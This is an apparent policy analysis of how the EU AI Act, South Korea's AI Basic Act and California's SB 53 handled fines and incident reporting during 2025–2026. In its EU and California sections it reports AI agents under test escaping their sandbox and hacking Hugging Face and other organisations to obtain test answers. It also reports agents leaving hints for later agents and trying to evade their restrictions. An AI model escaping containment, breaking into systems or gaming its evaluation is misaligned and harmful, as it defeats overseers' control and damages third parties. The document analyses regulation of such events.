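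The Commission used the remaining time to prepare for enforcement. On 20 July 2026, it adopted rules for testing models and conducting proceedings. The rules entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). For the eight days before that, the Commission could impose fines but lacked the detailed procedure for doing so. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts, which can alert the AI Office to dangerous models, first met only around the end of the period.

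The Commission has said little about the incident reports it received. The earliest reports identified in press coverage date from July 2026, in the last weeks of the period. It is therefore unclear whether companies had nothing to report during the previous eleven months, reported in confidence, or failed to report incidents. A yearly count of reports by type of harm would have answered part of this question without naming any company.

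### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* describes a test OpenAI was running on 9 July 2026 to see how well its models could exploit software vulnerabilities. The agent being tested was supposed to stay inside an isolated environment, but it found a previously unknown flaw in a server that stored software packages and used it to reach the internet. It then broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to its test. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of the agent's actions.

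Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agent was responsible, and said it had informed law enforcement. Five days later, OpenAI acknowledged that its models were behind the breach (The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). In response to the incident, Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and announced on 30 July that it had found three cases in which its Claude models had entered other organisations' systems. A day later, Commission officials said both companies had informed them before going public (The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*).

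At that point, the Commission could ask OpenAI for its logs but could not demand them. One official left open whether a more formal follow-up would be needed. The gap had little effect on the Commission because its enforcement powers began 12 days after OpenAI's admission. If the same thing had happened in September 2025, the Commission would have had to rely on OpenAI's cooperation for almost a year. Soares reports that the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, called the timing "an uncomfortable coincidence" and complained that Europe had responded with silence.

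OpenAI's report is weak evidence that companies will report without a threat of fines. Hugging Face had already found the intrusion, published an account and gone to the police, so OpenAI had little chance of keeping its role secret for long. Anthropic's disclosure is better evidence, because the company found the three cases in its own records. But it did so while the whole industry was under scrutiny, and it disclosed them three days before the Commission's powers began. Neither disclosure is strong evidence of how a company would behave midway through the period, when the industry was under little scrutiny.

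### Incidents that outsiders found

Four researchers found that, between 11 May and 2 July 2026, AI agents had used DseWiki, a German website for programmers, to store results and leave hints for later agents. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026) gives the researchers' count of 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, some of which tried to get around their own restrictions or exploit security flaws in the site. OpenAI confirmed on 5 September that its agents were involved but disputed parts of the researchers' interpretation. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) cites a report by The Next Web that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks.

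On 11 September, independent security researchers published an account of another incident. They said OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software packages, in May and tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm they had tried to exploit the flaw. A Commission spokesman said OpenAI had not filed a formal incident report about RubyGems, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026).

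| Incident | Who first made it public | Known report to the Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Hugging Face | Yes, from OpenAI |
| Three intrusions during Anthropic's tests | Anthropic | Yes, Anthropic informed officials before announcing them |
| DseWiki, May to July 2026 | Researchers | Accounts conflict |
| RubyGems, May 2026 | Researchers | No formal report by 18 September |

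Press reports disagree about whether OpenAI reported the DseWiki incident. CNA's *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says*, a Reuters story of 7 September, states that OpenAI sent a report on the website. Euractiv wrote eleven days later that OpenAI had not reported that incident. In ABC Color's quotation, the spokesman confirms "an incident report" from OpenAI without naming the incident, which may explain the confusion. He also declined to say when the report arrived. If OpenAI did report DseWiki, it may have done so before August, or only after the researchers had published their findings. These possibilities would lead to very different conclusions about the reporting-only period.

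Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading "serious incident" narrowly, since it reported only the gravest case. That reading might be legally correct, because nobody died in the RubyGems incident and, if OpenAI's account is right, hardly any harm occurred. But the episode is also an example of detection asymmetry, since the Commission could not check OpenAI's judgement until outsiders published evidence. A week after the RubyGems account appeared, OpenAI had disclosed further cases of unexpected behaviour by its models and announced an internal framework for faster reporting.

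### Whether the duty covers tests before release

Lawyers also disagree about whether the Hugging Face incident fell under the Act. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development that take place before a company puts a model on the market. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, a paper from the think tank cep, argues that the model was unreleased and the test was internal, whereas the duty to report incidents applies to providers of models on the market. On this reading, OpenAI told the Commission about the incident without being required to.

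Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the incident was reportable but warn that future ones may not be. According to Hardwareluxx's account of reporting by Euronews, a Commission official also took a broader view than cep, saying that the Act can apply if a model escapes from its test environment and affects the EU market. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and an agent that attacks another company's servers is arguably operating in those conditions. However, losing control of a planned closed test does not by itself make it a real-world test. Cep's argument also protects only a model that was not yet on the market, and Soares reports that two OpenAI models powered the agent.

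Penalties would not remove this uncertainty, because a company that believes an incident falls outside the law has no reason to fear a fine for not reporting it. A reporting-only year could have revealed the problem early if a similar case had arisen in the autumn of 2025. But the incident that exposed the gap in the text came three weeks before enforcement began, too late for the Commission to settle the question beforehand.

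### The first formal requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month of gaining its powers. Mätzler dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) dates them to 29 August. Mills dates them to 1 September, the day the Commission publicly confirmed them.

Mondaq describes two sets of questions. The first covered model safety and security, tests by outside evaluators, and monitoring after release, and its recipients included developers of some of the most advanced models. The second went to more than 30 companies that had neither published the required summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Arab48 instead describes replies about safety and security from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, so it is not entirely clear who received which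 questions.

If Mondaq's account is right, the second set of requests is the best available measure of compliance during the reporting-only period. The training-data summary is a public document, so anyone could see that it was missing. A year after the duty began, more than 30 companies had still not published one. Some of them may have had only older models, for which the deadline is August 2027, and we cannot calculate a compliance rate without the total number of providers. Still, a large group of companies had neither published the summary nor spoken to the regulator before receiving a formal letter.

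Cornelißen reports that on 11 September a Commission spokesman told providers to get "their house in order" and said the Commission could restrict or recall models in extreme cases. In mid-October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. According to Hardwareluxx, the Commission had found their voluntary answers insufficient and wanted details about security, external evaluations and the monitoring of model use. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) notes that lawyers were still disputing the Act's reach.

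The public did not know in October whether the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic simple requests or formal decisions. The Commission had not established a breach or imposed a penalty. In July, it could not have compelled either company to provide the kind of information it later asked for.

A fine would take much longer. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the European Commission opens proceedings, sends the company its preliminary findings and allows at least 21 days for a written reply before it decides. The company can then ask the EU's Court of Justice to cancel or reduce the fine, though the court can also increase it. In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures before opening proceedings, including keeping a model off the market.

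### Can the Commission punish earlier failures?

Suppose a company learned of a serious incident in March 2026 and did not report it. The company had a duty to report it in March, but the Commission could not fine anyone until August. Neither Article 101 nor Article 113 states whether the Commission can now fine the company for that failure, and the EU's courts have not ruled on this.

Companies could arguably be fined for breaches that predate the enforcement powers, because failing to report was already illegal. Article 113 delayed the power to fine but not the duty itself, and Article 101 does not limit fines to breaches after a certain date. Companies have also known the maximum fine since the EU published the Act in 2024. In *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005), a case about a cartel of pipe manufacturers, the Court of Justice allowed the Commission to calculate fines under stricter guidelines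 issued after the conduct began, because companies should have foreseen that fines might rise within the legal maximum.

The pipe manufacturers, however, could already have been fined when they formed their cartel, whereas an AI provider could not be fined at all in March 2026. Article 49 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids a heavier penalty than the one that applied at the time of the offence. It concerns criminal offences, but the EU's courts have also applied the underlying principles to large administrative fines. A provider could add that lawmakers deliberately excluded Article 101 from the early start, and that the AI Office encouraged companies to see the year as a time for cooperation. The Future of Life Institute calls it an "adjustment period". A fine for conduct that ended before August 2026 would undermine that description.

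Limitation periods set how long a regulator can wait before punishing a breach. Recital 169 of the Act, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, calls for appropriate periods, and the Commission's regulation of July 2026 introduces them. They do not determine whether a breach from before August 2026 could ever lead to a fine.

The stronger argument is probably that a failure to report is a continuing breach. A company that learned of an incident in March and still has not reported it is breaking the law on 3 August, when the Commission can impose fines. The company could reply that the duty is to report "without undue delay", so the breach was complete by April and only its effects have continued. That seems less convincing, because the Commission still lacks the information and the company can still supply it. If a company filed a report in June that was due in March, its breach ended before the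 Commission's powers began, and a fine for the delay would be hard to defend.

The RubyGems incident of May 2026 could test this argument. OpenAI had filed no formal report by the middle of September, six weeks after the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August. The Commission would first have to show that the incident was serious enough to report, which OpenAI would surely contest. If the Commission succeeded, it could fine OpenAI for failing to report since 2 August and avoid the question of retroactive punishment.

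The Commission can also now request documents about events during the reporting-only year. A false or misleading answer is a new breach, committed after August 2026, for which Article 101 allows a fine of up to 3% of the provider's turnover. Companies that signed the safety and security chapter have promised to keep records of serious incidents for at least five years, so the evidence should survive. This comes close to a look-back that punishes only concealment, because a provider has little to fear from admitting an honest mistake made in 2025 but risks a fine if it hides the mistake when formally asked. Under the incentive formula from the previous section, even a modest chance of such a request gives a very large company reason to report.

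### Dialogue or early fines

Before the enforcement powers took effect, researchers and civil-society organisations wrote to the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, and its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, asking the Commission to use them "with confidence and resolve". They argued that the system's credibility depended on penalties in appropriate cases. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. She wanted the AI Office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models, without waiting for a major incident.

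A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office intended to maintain a "constructive dialogue" with providers. On its Q&A page, the Commission calls technical compliance dialogues the "first tool of choice" and says this does not change in August 2026. Formal powers are for cases where dialogue proves insufficient.

Staffing partly explains this caution. The AI Office had 145 employees in July 2026, including 34 in its regulation and compliance team and 38 in its AI safety team. The Commission has proposed adding 38 employees to the office, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Politics may be another reason. After the Commission announced a fine of €890 million against Google under a different digital law, President Trump accused the EU of robbing American companies and threatened it with serious consequences. However, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Axel Voss, a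 German member of the European Parliament from von der Leyen's party, complained that enforcement of the AI Act fell short of what he wanted.

The first months support the critics more than the Commission, though the evidence is thin. Dialogue depends on companies being willing to talk, and more than 30 apparently were not. The Commission received no formal report about RubyGems, even though OpenAI was in close contact with the AI Office. But an early fine over the Hugging Face incident would also be risky. If the Court of Justice decided that the Act does not cover tests before release, the Commission would lose its first case and companies could cite the ruling to justify staying silent. A missing training-data summary would make a safer first case, because the duty is clear and anyone can check compliance, but pursuing it would do much less to prevent a dangerous incident.

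### High-risk systems: no duty and no reports

For high-risk AI systems, the EU delayed the duties themselves. The Digital Omnibus moved them to December 2027 for Annex III systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses borrowers, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

Article 73 sets a separate incident-reporting duty for these systems. A provider must report to a national authority within 15 days of learning of a serious incident, within 10 days if someone may have died, and within two days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It can send an incomplete report first and add the details later. The authority then has seven days to take measures, according to Latham & Watkins.

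The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) dates from September 2025, when the Commission still expected the duty to report these incidents to apply from August 2026. The draft guidance interprets the duty broadly, to include harm that an AI system causes only indirectly. For example, a provider would have to report an incident in which its system misread a medical test and a doctor then made a harmful decision because of it.

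Providers of Annex III systems will probably have nothing to report under Article 73 until December 2027. The article binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the Omnibus postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Read on its own, Article 73 could appear to have applied since August 2026, because it is in the chapter on monitoring systems after their release, while the postponed requirements for high-risk systems are in an earlier chapter.

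When the high-risk rules start to apply, national authorities should be able to impose fines from the first day, because the Act's general penalties have been in force since August 2025. Companies that sell recruitment or credit-scoring software will therefore go from having no duty to report under Article 73 to facing fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover if they fail to report. National authorities will have to judge the first reports without experience from a trial year.

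Lawmakers could have kept the original date for incident reporting under Article 73 while postponing the technical requirements, since the missing standards mattered much less for reporting. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act takes this approach, starting incident reporting before the main product rules. To do the same for AI, the EU would have had to apply the classification of high-risk systems in 2026, so that companies knew whether the reporting duty covered them.

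## South Korea: fines and investigations deferred by the ministry

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. The Ministry of Science and ICT, which administers the Act, has had the power to investigate and fine companies since then, but decided to defer both for at least a year. This is enforcement discretion, whereas the European Commission had no power to fine during its reporting-only year.

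The National Assembly passed the Act in December 2024 by merging 19 bills (Choi, 2025, *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI*). *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026) argues that the ministry had reasons to prefer a quick law to a good one, and that it modeled the law on the EU's AI Act but made the rules less strict. Two days before the Act took effect, the ministry's head of AI policy, Kim Kyung-man, told reporters that he did not think the law was perfect and that legislators had compared it to a vehicle setting off with its doors open (SBS, *AI 기본법 시행 앞두고…정부 "규제보다 진흥"*).

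### Filing safety results with the ministry

Article 32 comes closest to a reporting duty. It requires developers of the most powerful models to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, and to run a risk management system that monitors and responds to safety incidents. They must then submit the results to the ministry, as the law firm Shin & Kim explains in *AI Basic Act Update* (2026).

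The Act itself sets no deadline for reporting an individual incident. If a developer's agent broke into another company's servers, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, Article 32 would require the developer to have a system for detecting and handling the intrusion. The ministry would receive a description of that system, which is much less than the EU's Article 55 requires.

Article 32 covers a model only if its training used at least 10^26 computing operations, it uses state-of-the-art technology, and it risks affecting people's fundamental rights broadly and seriously. The Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that the computing threshold matches the one in American laws and is ten times the EU's.

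The ministry says that no model qualifies. Kim told reporters in January 2026 that no AI in Korea or abroad met the criteria, according to ZDNet Korea's *정부 "AI기본법, 위험 대비 제도일 뿐…과도 규제 아냐"* (2026). ZDNet Korea's *글로벌진출 위해 AI신뢰 갖춰야...정부, 기업 지원하겠다* (2026) reports that the vice minister, Ryu Je-myung, described the duty as a precaution against superintelligent AI trained with around 10^26 operations and said that no such AI existed yet.

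Ryu's claim about computing is believable for Korean developers but looks wrong for foreign ones. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training, so 100,000 of them would reach 10^26 operations in about 29 days. The largest American developers have had clusters of that size since before the Act took effect. The ministry could still argue that none of their models meets the third condition, which requires a judgement about risk.

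If the ministry keeps to its view, no company has to file under Article 32, with or without a penalty. Korea's reporting-only period would then produce no filings from which the ministry could learn what a good one looks like. The threshold is also hard to apply. At a meeting in January 2026, Jung Ju-yeon of the industry group Startup Alliance said that computing use was almost impossible to measure for a whole AI system, which may combine several models, and asked the ministry to apply the threshold to single models instead.

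The ministry may drop the computing threshold. In March 2026 it set up a study group on reforming the Act and suggested a test based on a model's actual risk, according to ZDNet Korea's *시행 두 달만 재정비 나선 AI기본법…배포자·딥페이크·안전성 등 '수술대'* (2026). Such a test could cover dangerous models that needed less computing, but developers would find it harder to tell in advance whether they must file.

### What the ministry put off

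The ministry widened the deferral before it began. In November 2025, it promised at least a year without fines and said it was still collecting opinions on the deferral's length and method. On 6 January 2026, ministry official Choi Woo-seok said that investigations would also be deferred, according to ZDNet Korea's *AI기본법 시행 보름 앞으로…업계 '준비 부족' 토로* (2026).

The ministry said on 21 January that it would still investigate and impose fines in exceptional cases such as fatal accidents or serious human-rights violations, according to ZDNet Korea's *정부, AI기본법 시행 임박…"AI 산업 진흥·신뢰 우선"* (2026). Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content* also lists "national damage".

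These exceptions depend on harm, so a company would not trigger them just by failing to file its safety results. The ministry can see that a developer has filed nothing, but it may not know how much computing the developer used and would normally have to investigate to find out. Under the deferral, it would investigate only after a death or a comparably serious event.

Few breaches of the Act lead directly to a fine. Chambers and Partners' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* lists three grounds for a fine, each with a maximum of 30 million won (about $20,000). For other breaches, the ministry first orders the company to correct the problem and can fine it only if it ignores the order.

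| Duty | Who has it | What can follow a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Tell users in advance that a product uses AI | Providers of generative or high-impact AI | Fine |
| Appoint a Korean representative | Large foreign providers without a Korean office | Fine |
| Label AI-generated output | Providers of generative AI | Corrective order, then a fine |
| Take safety measures and publish the main points | Providers of high-impact AI | Corrective order, then a fine |
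| Submit safety results | Developers of the most powerful models | Corrective order, then a fine |

A developer that does not submit its safety results will therefore get a warning first, even after the deferral ends. This has the same weakness as a cure period. Because the maximum fine is so low, some developers might ignore even the order.

### Whether corrective orders are deferred too

Most breaches lead to a fine only through a corrective order, so it matters whether the ministry has deferred those orders too. Shin & Kim write that it has, and count the orders as part of the deferred investigations. The US International Trade Administration's guide for exporters, *South Korea AI Basic Act*, mentions only investigations and fines.

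The ministry's wording supports the narrower reading. Its November 2025 release mentions only fines, and the January statements reported in the Korean press mention fines and investigations. One account of the 20 January briefing refers to "administrative sanctions such as" fines and investigations, which could include orders but does not mention them.

In practice, the two readings seldom lead to different results. The power to issue orders is in Article 40, which Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026) translates under the heading "Fact-finding investigations". The ministry would usually have to investigate before it could show that a company had broken the law. But the draft decree lets it skip an investigation when it already has enough evidence, such as when a deepfake visibly carries no label. The ministry could then arguably order a correction during the deferral without breaking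 its promise, although it could not fine a company that ignored the order.

### How easily the ministry can change its mind

The deferral is a ministry policy with no basis in the Act, which has allowed fines since its first day in force. In April 2025, Democratic Party legislator Hwang Jung-a introduced a bill to suspend the Act's regulatory provisions for three years, but the Act took effect without such a suspension.

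As a result, the ministry can extend the deferral without a vote in the Assembly. It promised "at least" a year and set no end date, so it could even extend the deferral without announcing it. Ryu has also promised that Korea will not apply AI regulation before other countries do. The EU has postponed its main rules for high-risk systems until December 2027, so this promise, taken literally, would give the ministry a reason not to enforce its own rules for high-impact AI until then.

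The ministry can end the deferral just as easily. After a scandal, it could resume investigations within days or widen the exceptions to fit the case. Park describes how the ministry similarly used decrees and guidelines in other decisions to change the logic of the law, instead of asking the Assembly to amend it. Companies get relief sooner than they would through an amendment, but that relief is less secure.

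A look-back is also easier to defend in Korea than in the EU. A company that failed in March 2026 to tell users in advance that its product used AI broke a rule that already carried a fine, so the objection to retroactive punishment has little force. The company would instead argue that it had relied on an official promise, and Korean administrative law protects reasonable reliance on an agency's statements. The ministry has promised to wait before fining companies, but it is unclear whether it could later fine them for violations during that period. It would help if the ministry clarified this.

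### The help desk

The ministry focused on advice and set up an AI Basic Act Help Desk, run by the Korea Software Industry Association, where companies can ask questions confidentially and anonymously. The desk had received 461 online consultations by late September 2026, according to journalist 조's *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* (2026).

| Subject | Online consultations | Share |
|---|---|---|
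| Transparency duties | 212 | 46% |
| Whether a system is high-impact | 117 | 25% |
| Everything else | 132 | 29% |

The total is small, at about one online consultation for every four companies covered. The ministry estimates that Korea has about 2,500 AI companies and that the Act covers some 1,800 of them. A ZDNet Korea headline in January 2026 predicted tens of thousands of questions a year, but by the end of March another reported that weekly consultations had fallen to a third of their earlier level. Companies may have found their answers in the published guidelines, or they may have lost interest once they knew that nobody would fine them, but the figures are not enough to determine which.

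The consultations showed where the rules were hard to follow. Under the ministry's guidelines, a company can mark AI-generated content with an invisible watermark, but must then also tell users at least once, in text or speech, that AI made it. Companies complained that this left them little reason to use invisible marks. A lawyer told 조 that the duty would work better if it fell on the developers of AI models, who have the technical means to add such marks, rather than on the businesses that use the models. A bill from the legislator Ahn Cheol-soo would similarly make developers responsible for machine-readable marks and service providers responsible for visible ones.

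But help desk questions concern what a company should do, not what has gone wrong, and they usually come from companies that are trying to comply. None of the 461 consultations required anyone to disclose a failure, and if an anonymous caller mentioned one, the ministry would have nobody to follow up with. After a year of consultations, the ministry should know a good deal about its own drafting but rather little about how AI fails in Korea.

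### Which systems are high-impact

A quarter of the consultations concerned high-impact AI, the Act's counterpart to the EU's high-risk systems. *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a translation published by the American research centre CSET, defines high-impact AI as systems that can significantly affect human life, safety or fundamental rights and that operate in a listed field, such as energy, health care, transport, hiring or lending.

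Companies have to decide for themselves whether this describes their product. They can ask the ministry to confirm their answer. Under the draft decree, confirmation takes 30 days and can take 60. A provider of high-impact AI must have a risk management plan, explain how its system reaches results, protect users, put named people in charge of supervision, and keep the documents for five years. It must also publish the main points, leaving out trade secrets.

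In January the ministry interpreted "high-impact" very narrowly. Kim said a system qualifies only if it works without any human involvement, so software that recommends job applicants or helps assess loans is outside the rules as long as a person makes the final decision. On this reading, only vehicles that drive themselves at Level 4 or above, without a human ready to take over, were likely to qualify. The statutory definition contains no such condition and names hiring and loan assessments as examples.

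Ten months later, lawyers were still unsure how the Act applied. *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (김, 2026) describes a seminar in November 2026 at which the lawyer Kang Ji-won said that a human decision does not settle the matter. If a bank employee looks at an AI system's score before refusing a loan, someone still has to work out how much the score influenced the refusal. Kang also described a bank that builds its own system to assess loans. The bank could argue that it provides customers with loans, not AI, so the Act does not apply to it. Applicants might then never learn that AI had assessed them, and would have little chance to contest the result.

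In October 2026 the Federation of Korean Industries, which represents large companies, asked for 19 changes to the Act and objected to treating AI that a company uses only internally like a service for customers, according to *사내용 AI까지 규제?* (박, 2026). Internal AI can include both a tool that summarises meetings and one that decides who gets a mortgage, and a useful exemption would have to distinguish between them.

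The ministry has begun revising its guidelines on high-impact AI. It aims to publish them in January 2027, or by the end of June at the latest, according to 서울신문's *“AI 늦출 여유 없다”…정부, 고영향 AI 기준 내년 상반기 구체화* (2026). But new guidelines may not be enough. A law professor at Hanyang University told 조 that such a basic test belongs in a statute or a binding decree, because companies must be able to predict how it will apply to them.

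### A moratorium or the right order?

*S. Korea* (Lee, 2025) reports that civil-society groups called the regulation "virtually non-existent" when the ministry published the draft decree and the planned deferral. Their complaint has become stronger since, because the ministry believes that no model meets the Article 32 threshold, recognises hardly any high-impact systems, and investigates almost nobody. Most companies are left with only the transparency duties, which nobody is enforcing either. The deferral is still not a complete moratorium, since the duties bind companies and the ministry can act after a death. But a company that ignored the Act entirely in 2026 and hurt nobody faced little risk of an investigation or a fine.

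Startups see the investigation itself as the danger. At an April 2025 meeting with the ministry, one founder said that a malicious complaint could destroy a young company without lawyers by forcing it to divert staff and time to answering officials, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Government to Ease 'Fact-Finding Investigation' Clause in AI Basic Act*. The fear is reasonable because lawyers and lost working time could easily cost more than the highest fine, which is about $20,000. The draft decree partly addresses this fear by letting the ministry decline to investigate complaints made for improper purposes, a safeguard that can remain after the deferral ends.

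Deferring investigations weakens the ministry more than deferring fines. The fines are too small to deter large developers, but an investigation lets the ministry obtain documents that a company would rather withhold. The ministry could have suspended fines for everyone and still questioned the largest providers, which have legal departments to respond. By suspending both fines and investigations, it spared startups but gave up its best means of checking whether foreign developers had passed the computing threshold.

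Frederico Costa, who leads AI policy work in the region for Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business, told a conference in Seoul in October 2026 that Korea had used the first year for guidance before enforcement, which he called "the right order" (심, 2026). He often recommends Korea as an example to other governments. Amazon sells AI services in Korea and rents computing power to other companies that do, so it benefits directly when a regulator delays enforcement. Costa also argued that duties work best when standards and guidance already exist. Korea only partly meets that condition, because the duties for high-impact AI began a year or more before the revised guidelines that should clarify them.

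Nobody has published the share of Korean AI services that label their output or notify their users, so we cannot know whether a year of advice achieved as much as the threat of a fine would have. The ministry could measure compliance without investigating anyone, since its staff can open popular services and look for the notices. Counts in early 2026 and at the end of the year would have given both sides of the debate over extension better evidence.

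### After 22 January 2027

The promised minimum of one year ends on 22 January 2027. By early December 2026, the ministry had not announced what would follow.

Other changes to the law are moving ahead. The ministry's study group was due to produce a reform plan in the last quarter of 2026. *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026) counts nine amendment bills introduced between 22 June and 3 August alone. One would let the state designate and manage models that threaten national security or public safety, which could matter more for frontier developers than anything now in Article 32. On 6 November the presidential committee on AI strategy adopted principles for future AI laws, which 세계일보's *정부, AI 입법 기준 통일…초지능·사이버보안 등 7개 TF 가동* summarises. The committee wants legislators to amend existing laws, starting with the Basic Act, before writing new ones, and to respond fast when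 risks to life materialise. The summary does not mention the deferral.

An extension looks likely, at least for high-impact AI. Without one, companies would have only days or weeks to apply the guidelines before the minimum one-year grace period ends if the guidelines arrive in January. If they arrive in June, the ministry would have spent up to five months enforcing a test it was still rewriting. The case for waiting is weaker for the transparency duties, because the ministry has already published detailed guidance on notices and labels and answered more than 200 questions about them. It could start enforcing those duties in January and defer enforcement of the rest until the new guidelines are out.

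## California and New York: fines from the first day, or a later start for the whole law

California gave frontier developers no reporting-only period. The duties and fines in its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) both took effect on 1 January 2026, three months after the governor signed it. New York delayed its whole law until 2027. California's first year suggests that the definition of a reportable incident can matter more than when fines start.

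### Deadlines and recipients in California

Most of the reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to disasters.

| What the developer must send | Who must send it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Report of a critical safety incident | All frontier developers | 15 days after discovering it |
| Warning of an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | All frontier developers | 24 hours after discovering the risk |
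| Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using models internally | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets |

A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Developers send the 24-hour warning to whichever authority suits the incident, such as the police, so the Office may not be the first to hear of an emergency. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) leaves some doubt about whether a developer that has warned the police must also report to the Office within 15 days.

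An incident report can be very short. It gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether the developer was using the model internally. The Office must review every report from a developer and may review those from the public.

The Act also requires developers to publish a transparency report before or when they release a new frontier model, covering its intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must include summaries of their risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators took part. No agency has to approve the report. Large developers must also publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they manage catastrophic risks.

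### A ceiling of $1 million

Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties under the Act, which depend on severity and can reach $1 million per violation. A large developer risks a penalty if it fails to report an incident, omits a required document, misleads the public about its risks or fails to follow its own framework.

Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the Act sets no penalty for them. Their position resembles a reporting-only period with no end date. This group could include a well-funded laboratory that has trained a very large model but sells little.

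California's fine for a large developer, F in the incentive formula, is $1 million. With a 10% chance of discovery, the expected penalty is $100,000, which is too little to justify a report that costs $2 million. Even a certain fine would not be enough. In the EU, a developer with a turnover of €30 billion faces a maximum fine of €900 million. If we treat a euro as a dollar, a 1-in-900 chance of that fine after a European look-back produces the same expected penalty as a certain fine in California. One concealed incident could involve several violations, such as a missing report and a misleading statement, but a few million dollars is still a small sum for a company that size. California's immediate fines may therefore give the largest developers less financial reason to report than a penalty-free year followed by a credible look-back.

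### Starting before the reporting system was ready

The Office had still not released its official reporting system at the end of January 2026, according to a Mondaq article for company lawyers. In the meantime, developers had to use the contact details on the Office's website. Developers and members of the public can now file through a secure portal, according to the Office's web page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

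The late portal probably did little harm to incident reporting. A developer can email a date and a short description, so a readiness trigger tied to the portal would have postponed the duty to wait for a web form that developers didn't need. The summaries of internal risk are more sensitive because they may describe weaknesses that an attacker could use. A developer on the standard schedule would have owed its first summary around the end of March, so the Office had more time to build a safe channel for the summaries.

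A harder problem for companies was that both deadlines run from when a developer discovers an incident, and the Act does not define "discover". A developer with poor monitoring discovers incidents later and so gets a later deadline.

### The first alleged breach

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's framework required special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to prevent them from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The group said the model had reached that risk level and that OpenAI did not appear to have put the safeguards in place. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that its wording was ambiguous.

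No penalty over the release is publicly known. The episode shows an advantage of public filings. The Midas Project could compare OpenAI's framework with the model's safety report without access to internal information, so p is much higher for a broken public promise than for a hidden incident. But developers write their own frameworks, so a company that fears fines has a reason to promise less or word its promises loosely.

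### The attack that California's definition missed

California said that the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test, did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The break-in had looked like the kind of event the Act was meant to catch. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days, and The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* that those did not trigger the law either.

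The definition explains why. Nobody died or was injured. The Act defines "catastrophic risk" as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident, and the attack caused nothing close to that. The only other clause that might apply covers models that deceive their own developer to get around its controls. An agent that exploits a flaw in a server has arguably broken through the controls without deceiving anybody. A lawyer could argue that this was deception, but would also have to show that the agent's conduct demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk.

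In Europe, the dispute over the same attack was about whether the AI Act covers tests before release. California's SB 53 avoids that problem by expressly covering internal use of a model, but its harm threshold is so high that the reporting duty still did not apply to the attack.

### What an investigation found

Lecher (2026) reported in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* that Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation in September and sued OpenAI on 16 November. The suit alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models in a flawed environment and misled the public about its precautions. The suit's title page cites California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance statute, but not SB 53.

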